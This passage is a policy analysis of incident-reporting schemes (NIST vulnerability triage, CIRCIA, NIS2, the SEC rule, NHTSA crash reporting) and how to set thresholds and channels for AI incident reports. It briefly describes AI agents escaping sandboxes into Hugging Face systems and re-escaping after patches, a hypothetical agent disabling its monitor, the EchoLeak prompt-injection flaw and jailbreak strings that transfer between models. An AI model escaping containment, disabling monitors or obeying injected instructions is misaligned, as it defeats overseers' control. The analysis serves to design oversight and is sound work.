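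Since 15 April NIST has given priority to flaws on CISA's exploited list and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a presidential order defines as critical. It marks other entries "Not Scheduled", and it moved the backlog from before 1 March 2026 into this category, except for flaws on the exploited list. Users can ask for a particular entry by email. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST will no longer routinely calculate its own severity score if the numbering authority has already provided one.

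Vulnerabilities had their own reporting channel and its analysts still received more than they could handle, so separating hazards from incidents does not remove the need for triage. NIST's new priorities are sensible, but a flaw outside the prioritised software may now wait for analysis until attackers have exploited it. Losing the second score also removes a check on the numbering authority, which is often the company that made the faulty product.

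### From a breach to a mandatory report

The hospital whose records the gang has locked may have to file several reports under different thresholds. The table compares two US rules with the EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. CIRCIA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022.

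| | CIRCIA, as proposed | NIS2 | US securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Substantial cyber incident | Significant incident | Material incident |
| Who reports | Critical infrastructure organisations | Essential and important entities | Companies with publicly traded securities |
| First deadline | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom | 24 hours from awareness | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
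| Recipient | CISA | National authority or response team | The public |
| Near misses | No duty | Voluntary | No duty |

#### CIRCIA

Jaikaran (2024), in *CIRCIA*, a briefing for Congress, sets out CISA's proposed definition. An incident is *substantial* if it does any of the following:

- causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an organisation's systems
- seriously affects the safety or resilience of the systems that run physical equipment
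- disrupts the organisation's ability to do business
- exposes its data through a supplier, such as a cloud provider

The hospital would clearly qualify. Its report would include a timeline, the defences it had in place, the attackers' techniques, samples of their software and any vulnerability they are known to have used. An attack that its defences stopped would not qualify, because CIRCIA leaves out events that threatened a system without compromising it. Authorised security tests don't count either.

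CISA chose a fairly low threshold because it wants enough reports to recognise patterns of attacks. It expected 210,525 reports from up to 316,244 organisations over 11 years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The estimate includes follow-up reports and repeat filers, so most organisations might file nothing for years. The 11 years start in 2023, but CISA assumed that the rule would take effect in 2026, which leaves eight years of reporting at about 26,000 reports a year, or roughly 70 a day.

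CISA planned 70 positions for the programme in 2025, or about 375 reports per position each year, and some of those staff would also do other work. It estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which the government would pay $1.2 billion. Lawyers doubted that the volume would be manageable. Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for "Critical Infrastructure" Entities* predicted far more reports than CISA did, and JD Supra's *Navigating Profound Change* warned that CISA would receive reports of minor disruptions alongside those of serious threats.

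Nobody can check these predictions yet, because the rule isn't final. CISA missed its legal deadline in October 2025, and Poireault (2026), in *US*, reports that a target of May 2026 also passed. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

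#### NIS2

Under NIS2, an incident is *significant* if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. An intrusion that gives someone control of a power company's switches could therefore meet the threshold even if the intruder hasn't used them. This makes NIS2 better suited to precursors than a definition that requires harm to have occurred.

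The organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The early warning indicates whether the incident was probably deliberate and whether it could affect other countries, but it doesn't need to include a full explanation.

"Severe" is vague, so the European Commission set numerical thresholds for cloud companies, online marketplaces, social networks and some other digital providers. These companies must report an incident if it causes a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of their annual turnover, whichever is lower. A cloud provider must also report if its service is completely down for more than 30 minutes. It must report a partial disruption if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.

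Under these rules, smaller incidents also count together as one significant incident if they happen at least twice in six months, seem to have the same root cause and together pass the financial threshold. For example, a cloud company that lost €300,000 in March and another €300,000 in June from the same fault could have to report them, even though neither loss reached €500,000. An AI scheme could use a similar rule to detect aggregate harms if someone added up the cases.

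Organisations may also report near misses voluntarily under NIS2, and doing so creates no additional duties for them. The authorities may deal with mandatory reports first. This lets them focus on incidents already under way, but near-miss reports may wait longer when the authorities are busy.

#### The securities rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule in 2023 to inform investors. An incident is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC set no minimum loss, so a $10 million loss might be material for a small manufacturer but not for a large bank. A breach that reveals a new and dangerous method of attack might not be material.

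The four-day deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material, which it must make without unreasonable delay. Soon after the rule began, some companies used the section for material incidents to announce breaches that they had not found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to disclose those breaches in a different section, because investors would otherwise struggle to tell which incidents were material.

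### Duplicate duties and missing reports

Jaikaran writes that a US government council found more than 50 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, and states have their own data breach laws. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, held a panel with industry representatives in July 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, participants from finance described having to report one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA under the proposed rule within 24 to 72 hours, and to investors within four business days. Each rule defines a reportable incident differently.

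One report can sometimes meet two requirements. Electricity companies can already use an Energy Department form to satisfy a separate industry standard. CIRCIA would excuse an organisation from reporting to CISA if it makes a similar report to another agency that has an agreement with CISA. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says that officials have given a lot of attention to fitting the rule into existing requirements. Jaikaran doubts that regulators will give up their own reporting requirements, because they want reports for different purposes.

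Other channels receive suspiciously few reports, sometimes despite a low threshold on paper. The electricity standard covers attempts to compromise certain systems as well as successful attacks, but Ampyx Cyber reports that utilities filed only 16 reports in the standard's first four years. None described an incident that met the full reporting threshold. Attackers may have made few serious attempts, but utilities may also have underreported them, since each utility writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt and some disclose only what they must because they worry about where the details will end up.

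Investigators can rarely count the incidents that go unreported. The FBI could estimate the share for Hive, a gang that locked victims' data and demanded ransoms, because it had spent seven months inside the gang's systems and had access to its records. In January 2023, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. AI regulators could make a similar check by comparing a developer's incident reports with a sample of its logs.

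Agencies have also made poor use of the information they have. In 2022, GAO found that government programmes for sharing information on cyber threats often shared it late, tailored it poorly to recipients, and sent it without making clear what to do. The government also did not adequately track what happened to the information it shared. CISA's new reporting form, introduced in November 2026, might help with analysis. Mascellino explains that it uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' behaviour, so analysts can connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated.

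### One report for several authorities

Reporting is similarly duplicated in the EU. A hospital whose patient records are stolen may have to file one report under NIS2 and another under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a *single entry point*, where an organisation would submit its information once and the system would pass it to every authority that needs it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many".

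Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting* describes a portal that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would build and run. Organisations could add to their reports later, and authorities could retrieve them through their own systems. The portal would open at least 18 months after the law is approved, with a possible delay of another six months. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the existing triggers and deadlines in NIS2 would stay the same.

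The main argument for the portal is that security staff should spend the first hours of an attack stopping it instead of filling in forms. Taylor Wessing adds that the portal should improve coordination between authorities. Telefónica, a large telecoms company, supports the portal in *Regulatory Simplification* but warns that ENISA would need substantially more resources. The Commission expects to save businesses and others at least €1 billion a year, but that estimate covers its whole package of digital reforms, including changes to cookie banners.

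Slaughter and May question how much simpler reporting would become. The hospital would still have to send an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2, while the proposal would require GDPR notification only for higher-risk breaches and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The hospital might therefore have to use the same portal several times to submit different information. National governments also worried about compatibility with their own systems and about storing so many sensitive reports in one place. If the portal failed, reports might not reach any authority.

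These objections have changed the plan. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a position that rejects the central portal, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Each country would have its own entry point instead. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that there would also be an EU-level information point and more consistent rules for cross-border incidents. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

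Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products and software to report through one ENISA platform. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists two reportable events: a vulnerability that attackers are known to be exploiting, and an incident with a severe effect on a product's security. Manufacturers don't have to report a vulnerability that nobody has exploited.

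The platform receives reports of both vulnerabilities and severe incidents but keeps them distinct. Both require an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, while the one on a severe incident is due within a month of the second notification.

Markovic (2026) explains in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the manufacturer sends its report to one national response team, which forwards it to teams in other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time, but in exceptional circumstances it sees only part of the report at first. A manufacturer that picks the wrong country may have to file again, which is a serious inconvenience given the 24-hour deadline. The platform will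 accept voluntary reports of near misses in a later phase. It has been open for less than three months, which is too short to judge whether sharing reports helps detect attacks sooner.

### Carrying flaw disclosure over to AI

Coordinated disclosure has already worked for some flaws in AI models. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 memorised passages. The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later.

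The CVE system also covers software built around a model. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned an identifier to EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to leak company data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers.

Many other problems with AI models have no obvious place in this system. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English has a flaw, even though nobody has attacked it. In 2025, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed standard *AI flaw reports* that would cover problems of this kind as well as security holes. They also wanted developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and called for a centre to pass reports to every developer affected. Sharing reports matters because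 an attack that works on one model often works on others. In 2023, researchers found that strings of odd characters designed to defeat the safeguards of freely available models also worked on ChatGPT and its competitors.

The AI Vulnerability Database, run by a nonprofit, directly adapts the CVE model. It assigns identifiers to general weaknesses and attaches more detailed reports, ideally with repeatable measurements. Its categories cover ethics and performance as well as security, so a biased model can have an entry. Reporting is voluntary and developers don't have to respond, whereas a CVE identifier usually starts an established process of fixes and updates.

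Deciding what counts as a flaw is also harder for a model that people can use for almost anything. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's own safety programme paid for findings that showed its documentation needed to change, so testers could use the documentation as a standard for judging the model. This standard works less well if the documentation is vague, because the developer can say that it never promised anything different.

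### Where an AI model differs from ordinary software

A security researcher normally proves a vulnerability by giving the steps that trigger it. Anyone with the same version of the software can repeat them, and the company can use them to check that its fix works. A language model may respond differently to the same prompt, so one alarming transcript does not show how often the behaviour happens.

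Suppose an AI agent disables its monitor in one of every 10,000 tasks. An investigator would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the developer retrains the agent and then runs 1,000 tests, the developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures even if the training changed nothing. Yet an agent that carries out ten million tasks a day would disable its monitor about 1,000 times a day. The developer is more likely to reproduce the failure by recreating the conditions of the original event, but it may not know which conditions mattered.

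A *patch*, a small software change that removes a flaw, may not exist for a model either. A programmer can find and correct the faulty lines in Log4j, but nobody can edit a model's billions of weights that precisely. OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from repeating a word forever, but the model would still have memorised its training data, and another prompt might extract it. Retraining can change the underlying behaviour, but it may also affect many other behaviours. Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can keep using the old version whatever the developer does.

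Cybersecurity also assumes that the flaw and the attacker are separate. In the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through ordinary vulnerabilities that engineers could close. But the agents' readiness to look for such gaps came from the model itself, so they got out again after the repairs. A report that described only the gaps would have led to the right patches without explaining why they were insufficient.

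This also weakens the case for a fixed disclosure deadline. A company can usually correct a login flaw within 90 days, and publication then helps customers more than attackers. But if nobody knows how to remove a dangerous behaviour in an AI model, publishing the prompt that triggers it may give attackers a method that works for months. Other developers still need to know about the behaviour so that they can test their own models, but they can often do this from a description of it and the conditions in which it appeared, without the exact prompt.

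## Setting a reporting threshold

Reporting thresholds vary widely. CISA proposed a fairly low one for cyberattacks and expects about 26,000 reports a year. California's threshold for mass harm is so high that it may produce no reports for decades. The designers of an AI reporting scheme can estimate how a threshold will perform before they adopt it, usually with a few lines of arithmetic.

### Why most flags are false alarms

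Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged reports that are true precursors, follows from the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 reports a year and 20 of them describe precursors, a base rate of 0.02%. Its first screen flags 90% of the precursor reports and 1% of the rest. Few real screens are this accurate, yet the agency would still get about 1,000 false alarms along with 18 precursor reports, so fewer than 2% of the flagged reports would describe precursors.

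Catching the last two precursors would barely change that figure, leaving only 2% of flags real. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it, to 3.5%. An agency with too many false alarms should therefore first get better at recognising ordinary reports.

The table shows two other ways to raise the figure. One is to add a second stage in which specialists reread every report the screen flags, keeping 90% of the true precursors and wrongly keeping 5% of the rest. The other is to narrow the intake so that the agency accepts only developers' reports of certain events. This cuts the total to 2,000 reports but leaves out four of the 20 precursors because only outsiders noticed them.

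| Design | True precursors flagged | False alarms | PPV | Precursors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, 100,000 reports | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Two stages, 100,000 reports | 16 | 50 | 24% | 4 |
| One screen, 2,000 reports | 14 | 20 | 42% | 6 |

Both changes make a flagged report far more likely to be a real precursor, but both also miss some precursors. A report that specialists wrongly set aside stays in the agency's files, where a later search could find it, whereas the agency has no record of an event that its intake rules excluded. The figures for the second stage are optimistic, because a false alarm that passed the first screen is probably harder than average to dismiss.

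Nuclear regulators collect a narrow set of reports and screen them in two stages. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts only 165 event reports from US licensees in 2024, 24 of which passed the first screen.

A second stage can also discard a warning that the first stage caught. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for breaking the company's rules, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had banned the account but had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required. Eight months after the flag, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police.

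According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026), OpenAI has since changed its criteria, and under the new ones it would have referred the shooter to the police. One case can't show whether the new criteria are better overall. OpenAI will also refer more people who would never have hurt anyone, and the right threshold depends on how many.

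### What a miss costs

A PPV below 2% sounds hopeless, but whether it is depends on what an investigation costs and what it could prevent. An investigation is worth its cost if:

chance that the report is a true precursor > cost of investigating ÷ expected loss from missing a precursor

Suppose an investigation costs $20,000, and a missed precursor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster that the investigation would have prevented. The expected loss from a miss is $10 million, so the agency should investigate any report with more than a 0.2% chance of being a real precursor. Its flagged reports average 1.8%, so it should investigate them all, at a total cost of about $20 million, to avert an expected loss of $180 million. The reports it did not flag contain two precursors among nearly 99,000, or about 0.002%, so they are not worth investigating.

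Even if flagged reports are worth investigating on average, some may not be. If the screen gives each report a score, the agency should investigate the highest-scoring reports first and stop when the next report's chance falls to 0.2%. If it runs out of investigators before then, its capacity sets the cut-off, and the same calculation shows how much more it could usefully spend.

The result also depends heavily on the probability that a missed precursor leads to the disaster, which is a guess. If that probability is only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the cut-off rises to 20%. Flags from the first screen would no longer justify an investigation, but those that survived a second stage, at 24%, still would. A cheap second stage is therefore worth having, because it makes the decision less sensitive to the guess.

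Individual harms need a separate cut-off. If rechecking a benefit refusal costs $200 and a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $5,000, an officer should recheck any refusal with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. Applying the 4% cut-off to possible precursors would mean ignoring most of the flags in the first example.

### When nobody reports anything

A very high threshold avoids false alarms but may produce no information at all. If events happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is:

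P(no events) = e^(−λt)

This chance falls to 5% when λt is about 3. After one year without a report, officials can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three events a year. After ten years without one, the limit is about 0.3 events a year, or about one every three years. If companies report only half of what happens, both limits double.

A trigger might require more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If AI causes such an event once every 20 years on average, there is a 61% chance that a decade passes without one. If such events then became five times as frequent, the next year would still have a 78% chance of passing without one, so officials could not tell that anything had changed.

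The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a threshold like this for its reports to Congress on "abnormal occurrences". The NRC (2026) found that no event at a commercial nuclear power plant met the criteria in fiscal year 2025. It can still learn about plant safety because its precursor programme collects reports of much less serious events. A high threshold is useful for deciding what to report to legislators, provided that regulators also use a lower one to gather evidence.

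### Automated vehicles as a tested case

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving AI driving systems. Its Standing General Order names just over 100 companies and covers both *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving under set conditions, and *Level 2 driver assistance*, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

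NHTSA's order originally required a report within a day of any crash that involved a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The agency soon relaxed the deadline for airbag deployments and tow-aways, and it narrowed the order further in June 2025.

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update by day 10 | Five days |
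| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | Five days | Five days, automated driving only |
| Minor crash, automated driving only | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved or the automated vehicle did the striking |
| Nothing to report | Monthly statement | No report |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

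#### Volumes and duplicates

In September 2021, NHTSA predicted that it would get 3,400 reports a year on driver assistance, but by December, after five months of real reports, it had cut the figure to 1,000 (*Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, 2021). It expected 2,631 filings a year in all, including 1,056 statements that a company had nothing to report. An AI agency could reduce this uncertainty by running a trial period before it fixed its staffing.

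The number of filings then grew as the technology spread. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) forecasts 9,574 filings a year, more than three times the 2021 figure, even though the thresholds are now narrower. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 automated vehicle crashes that caused injury or damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the industry's estimate of the total distance these vehicles had driven rose from 70 million to 145 million miles.

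NHTSA wants early warning of defects rather than a ranking of companies, so it does not collect mileage under the order. A rising count of reports is therefore weak evidence of rising danger, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

Many filings described crashes that NHTSA already knew about. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) started with 3,773 filings on automated driving. Of these, 437 were older versions of reports that companies had since updated, and 363 described a crash that another filing covered. Another 305 fell outside the study's scope, which left 2,668 separate crashes.

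In 2021 NHTSA defended duplicate reports, arguing that a vehicle's maker and its operator may know different things, but the 2026 edition of its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes duplicates as having "little investigative value" and sometimes causing confusion. The same choice will arise in AI incident reporting when a developer and a deployer both learn of an incident. NHTSA's current rule, under which the second company reports only what is different, looks like a sensible compromise.

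#### What the reports contained

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, tried to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. IIHS (2026) excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. It then judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be milder than the crashes people normally report to the police, which left about 17% of the unique records.

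Mild crashes can reveal a defect. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2026 after 16 crashes, and mentions only one injury, which was minor. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes without yielding or keeping a safe distance. A rule that required reports only for crashes leading to hospital treatment would probably have excluded all 16.

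A threshold can also measure something different from what its designers intended. NHTSA used tow-aways as a sign of a serious crash, which works for ordinary cars. But Jang explains that fleet operators tow an automated vehicle whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang's severity test is met by 43% of the crashes if every tow counts as serious, but by 16% if only the other vehicle's tow counts. An AI reporting scheme that treated "the developer shut the model down" as a sign of danger could similarly identify the most cautious developers instead.

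The companies' wording can mislead a model used to screen reports. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify the crashes from the companies' written descriptions. Data on the vehicles' points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Its answers followed the companies' framing, even though its instructions were to rely on the contact alone. Also, 18% of crashes in which an airbag had deployed looked too minor for a police report because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. An AI agency that plans to screen reports with a model should collect basic facts, such as whether an agent reached an outside network, in separate fields.

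#### The effect of the 2025 changes

A short deadline helps only if somebody is ready to act on the report. NHTSA dropped its one-day deadline partly because its staff often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about noteworthy crashes.

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Much of the reduction comes from assuming that reports take less time. In 2021 industry groups objected that a report on driver assistance took 8 to 20 hours, and NHTSA used their figures, but it now assumes two hours. At eight hours each, the 9,574 filings would take about 77,000 hours.

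Reading the reports takes much less time. NHTSA assumes that three-quarters of them take an analyst 15 minutes each and the rest take two hours each. That adds up to 6,582 hours a year, or the work of three or four people. At the same pace, reading the 100,000 AI reports in the earlier example would take more than 30 people.

These estimates do not show whether NHTSA finds as many defects under the narrower order as it did under the old one. NHTSA says it kept the types of report that had most often informed its investigations. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it favours the kinds of failure that investigators have already seen. NHTSA also rejected a proposal to collect reports of near misses, because of the extra burden.

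#### Crashes that companies did not see

A company must report a crash only once it has *notice* of it. NHTSA defines notice broadly enough to include an unverified complaint, a lawsuit or a news story.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford using the company's hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed the driver of that car. Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia. Consumer Reports (2026) writes that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and after the second crash. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash from federal investigators a month after it happened.

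Ford's cars sent data to the company, but not direct signs of a crash such as an airbag deployment. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that NHTSA's database probably does not reflect the full extent of crashes involving driver assistance systems. The board recommended that new vehicles with these systems automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports proposed that any company able to monitor its vehicles be required to identify incidents, but NHTSA kept its definition of notice.

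NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* can make a careful company look dangerous. The order warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

### Four kinds of trigger

The trigger for reporting an AI incident can be based on actual harm, the model's behaviour, its capabilities, or whether the event surprised the people who knew the model best. Existing laws use the first three in various combinations.

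| Trigger | Ease of application | Expected volume | How a company can avoid reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | Easy once someone has established the harm and its cause | Thousands a year if one injury is enough, perhaps none for decades if 50 are needed | Dispute the cause, treat linked harms as separate or collect no data on outcomes |
| Model behaviour | Easy for specific actions in good logs, hard for deception | Up to thousands a day from one model | Give agents wide permissions, label real work as tests or keep few logs |
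| Dangerous capability | Hard, because it needs skilled testers and an agreed pass mark | A few for each new model | Test weakly or not at all |
| Surprise | Hard without written predictions | High for new kinds of system, then lower as developers learn | Predict vaguely, predict the worst or write nothing down |

A reporting threshold based on *harm* suits individual harms better than precursors. It encourages companies to stay ignorant of harms, as Ford was of its crashes, so it works best when hospitals, lawyers and families can report them too.

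*Behaviour* triggers work best when they name actions that an engineer can see in the logs, such as a connection to a forbidden network. A developer could weaken such a trigger by permitting its agents to connect to almost any network. The scheme could prevent this by setting a minimum list of forbidden actions. It also needs a rule for repeated failures, because even a rare failure can happen hundreds of times a day in a widely used agent.

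*Capability* triggers can give the earliest warning, before a model has done anything or anyone has misused it. They are also the easiest to avoid. A company that never tests whether its model can help design a pathogen has no finding to report. A company that does test could skip training the model on the relevant skill, give it too little time or hire testers who know little biology, and then truthfully report that the model failed. This trigger makes sense only if companies must also run specified tests, preferably with outside testers who can try to get the model's best performance.

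*Surprise* covers events that nobody thought to list. To apply it fairly, a developer has to write down its expectations in advance. Suppose it predicts that its agents will leave their sandboxes about twice a month. If escapes are independent, the chance of five or more in a month is about 5%, and the chance of seven or more is less than 0.5%. The developer could agree to report any month with seven or more escapes, as well as any kind of event it did not predict. The German wiki would probably have qualified as an unpredicted kind of event.

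A developer could predict 20 escapes a month to avoid ever being surprised, much as a drug company might list every possible side effect on a label. But this prediction would itself be informative, and officials could ask why the developer was running a system it expected to escape 20 times a month.

Companies can avoid all four triggers by not looking for incidents, so each threshold needs a matching duty to look for them. For the behaviour threshold, companies could be required to keep complete logs and let auditors check a random sample. If the auditors find ten reportable events in the sample and the company had reported only four of them, officials can estimate that about 60% of such events are missing from its reports and adjust their figures.

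### Counting repeated small harms

When one AI system slightly harms thousands of people, each event may be too minor to report on its own. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the EU's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence with a single cause. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that EU financial rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act already combine related technology failures that have the same root cause, and that NIS2 does much the same for some digital companies.

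An AI scheme could adapt the idea as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Cases involving the same system and the same type of harm within 180 days form a group. A company can separate them only by showing that they have different causes.
2. Each case scores 1 point for a minor harm, 3 for a moderate one and 9 for a serious one. A death is reportable by itself.
3. When the group reaches 30 points, it becomes one reportable event.
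4. The company then keeps a running total and reports again each time the total doubles.

Marie Noon lost money and medical care, so her refusal might score 9. Seven other people who called her lawyer about similar refusals would bring the total to 30 if their losses were moderate. At two or three calls a month, reaching that total would take about three months. None of the callers would have to prove that the software was failing other people.

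The doubling rule limits how many reports the agency receives about a widespread fault. If the same fault harmed 10,000 people at 3 points each, the total would be 30,000 points and the agency would receive ten reports. The rule could also apply to repeated precursors. A model's first escape would be reportable immediately, and the second, fourth and eighth escapes by the same route would also produce reports.

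A popular chatbot could reach 30 points within hours even if it rarely harmed anyone. One report about a common minor harm is still useful, but it should include the number of uses so that analysts can calculate a rate. Without that number, the rule would mostly identify the largest companies.

Some harms produce no complaints because the people affected can't see them, as with the defective letters about veterans' death benefits. A random check can detect these harms. If an auditor examines 400 of a system's 50,000 decisions at random and finds eight errors, the true error rate is probably between 0.9% and 3.9%, so more than 400 of the 50,000 decisions are probably wrong. Even at 1 point each, these errors total far more than the threshold, and the company should report them as a group without waiting for complaints.

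A company might try to reset the total by releasing a new version of the model every few months, so the total should carry over to each new version until tests show that the fault is gone. Companies might also class similar complaints under different types of harm. This is easier to catch if lawyers and charities can submit their own counts. Fernández Ashman and her co-authors note that the EU's draft guidance gives outsiders no structured way to report.

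The rule does not work for harms that arise from interactions between systems. The same paper describes how pricing algorithms at German fuel stations reacted to one another and raised prices without any agreement between the companies. Each company's software may have worked as designed, and a driver who paid a few cents more had no reason to complain about any one of them. An agency would need price data from the whole market, rather than incident reports, to detect this kind of harm.

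## Choosing one channel, two channels or a shared intake

A threshold determines which events people must report. The designers of a scheme also have to decide who receives the reports, and whether the same person reads about both a refused benefit and an escaped AI agent. They have three basic options.

In a *single channel*, everyone uses the same form, and one team sorts and analyses all the reports. With *separate channels*, developers report precursors to a specialist office, while the public reports harms to a consumer or rights agency. With a *shared intake*, everyone files in the same place, but different triage officers and analysts handle harms and precursors.

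| Design | Finding individual harms | Finding precursors |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Filers can't choose the wrong office, but staff looking for catastrophes may leave a benefit refusal until last | Staff receive outsiders' reports, but may never reach the few that matter |
| Separate channels | Staff know the relevant law and remedies, but people who choose the wrong office may give up | Experts have a short queue, but miss whatever only outsiders noticed |
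| Shared intake | Filers can't choose the wrong office and specialists handle their cases, unless someone misroutes them | Experts see outsiders' reports after colleagues have removed most of the others, but a sorting error can still lose one |

### How many precursors each design would find

Suppose people notice 20 precursors a year, and five of them reach only the public route because no developer reports them. As in the earlier threshold example, there are 100,000 reports a year, 2,000 of them from developers, and the screen flags 90% of precursors and 1% of everything else.

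A channel open only to developers can receive 15 of the 20 precursors, so it finds 13.5 a year on average. A shared intake screened equally well finds 18, but the number of false flags rises from about 20 to about 1,000, which is nearly 220 more false flags for each additional precursor found. If an investigation costs $20,000, each additional precursor costs about $4.4 million to find. That is worth paying if missing a precursor has an expected cost of $10 million, but far too much if the expected cost is $100,000.

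The comparison also changes if fixed staff numbers limit the agency to investigating 200 flagged reports a year. If it picks them at random from more than 1,000, it will investigate only three or four real precursors, far fewer than the developer-only channel would find. It can avoid this by having specialists reread the flagged public reports before anyone investigates. The last row of the table assumes that these specialists keep 90% of the real precursors and 5% of the false alarms.

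| Design | Precursors flagged | False flags | Precursors investigated, with room for 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-only channel | 13.5 | 20 | 13.5 |
| All reports, one screen | 18 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Shared intake, second reading of public reports | 17.6 | 69 | 17.6 |

At two hours a report, the second reading would take one analyst about a year. The first reading of 98,000 public reports would take about 30 people, but an agency that wants to help people like Marie Noon has to do that reading anyway. A shared intake therefore adds little to the cost of a working system for individual harms, but it would be an expensive way to look for precursors alone, because the agency would employ all those people to find about four more precursors a year.

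The result also depends on the share of precursors that only outsiders report. If it were one in 20 instead of five, the shared intake would find less than one more precursor a year than the developer-only channel. Nobody knows the real share. In 2026 a moderator noticed the agents on the German wiki, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. These cases show that outsiders can see important precursors, but not how often they do, because the public mostly hears about events that outsiders could see.

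### What nine industries do

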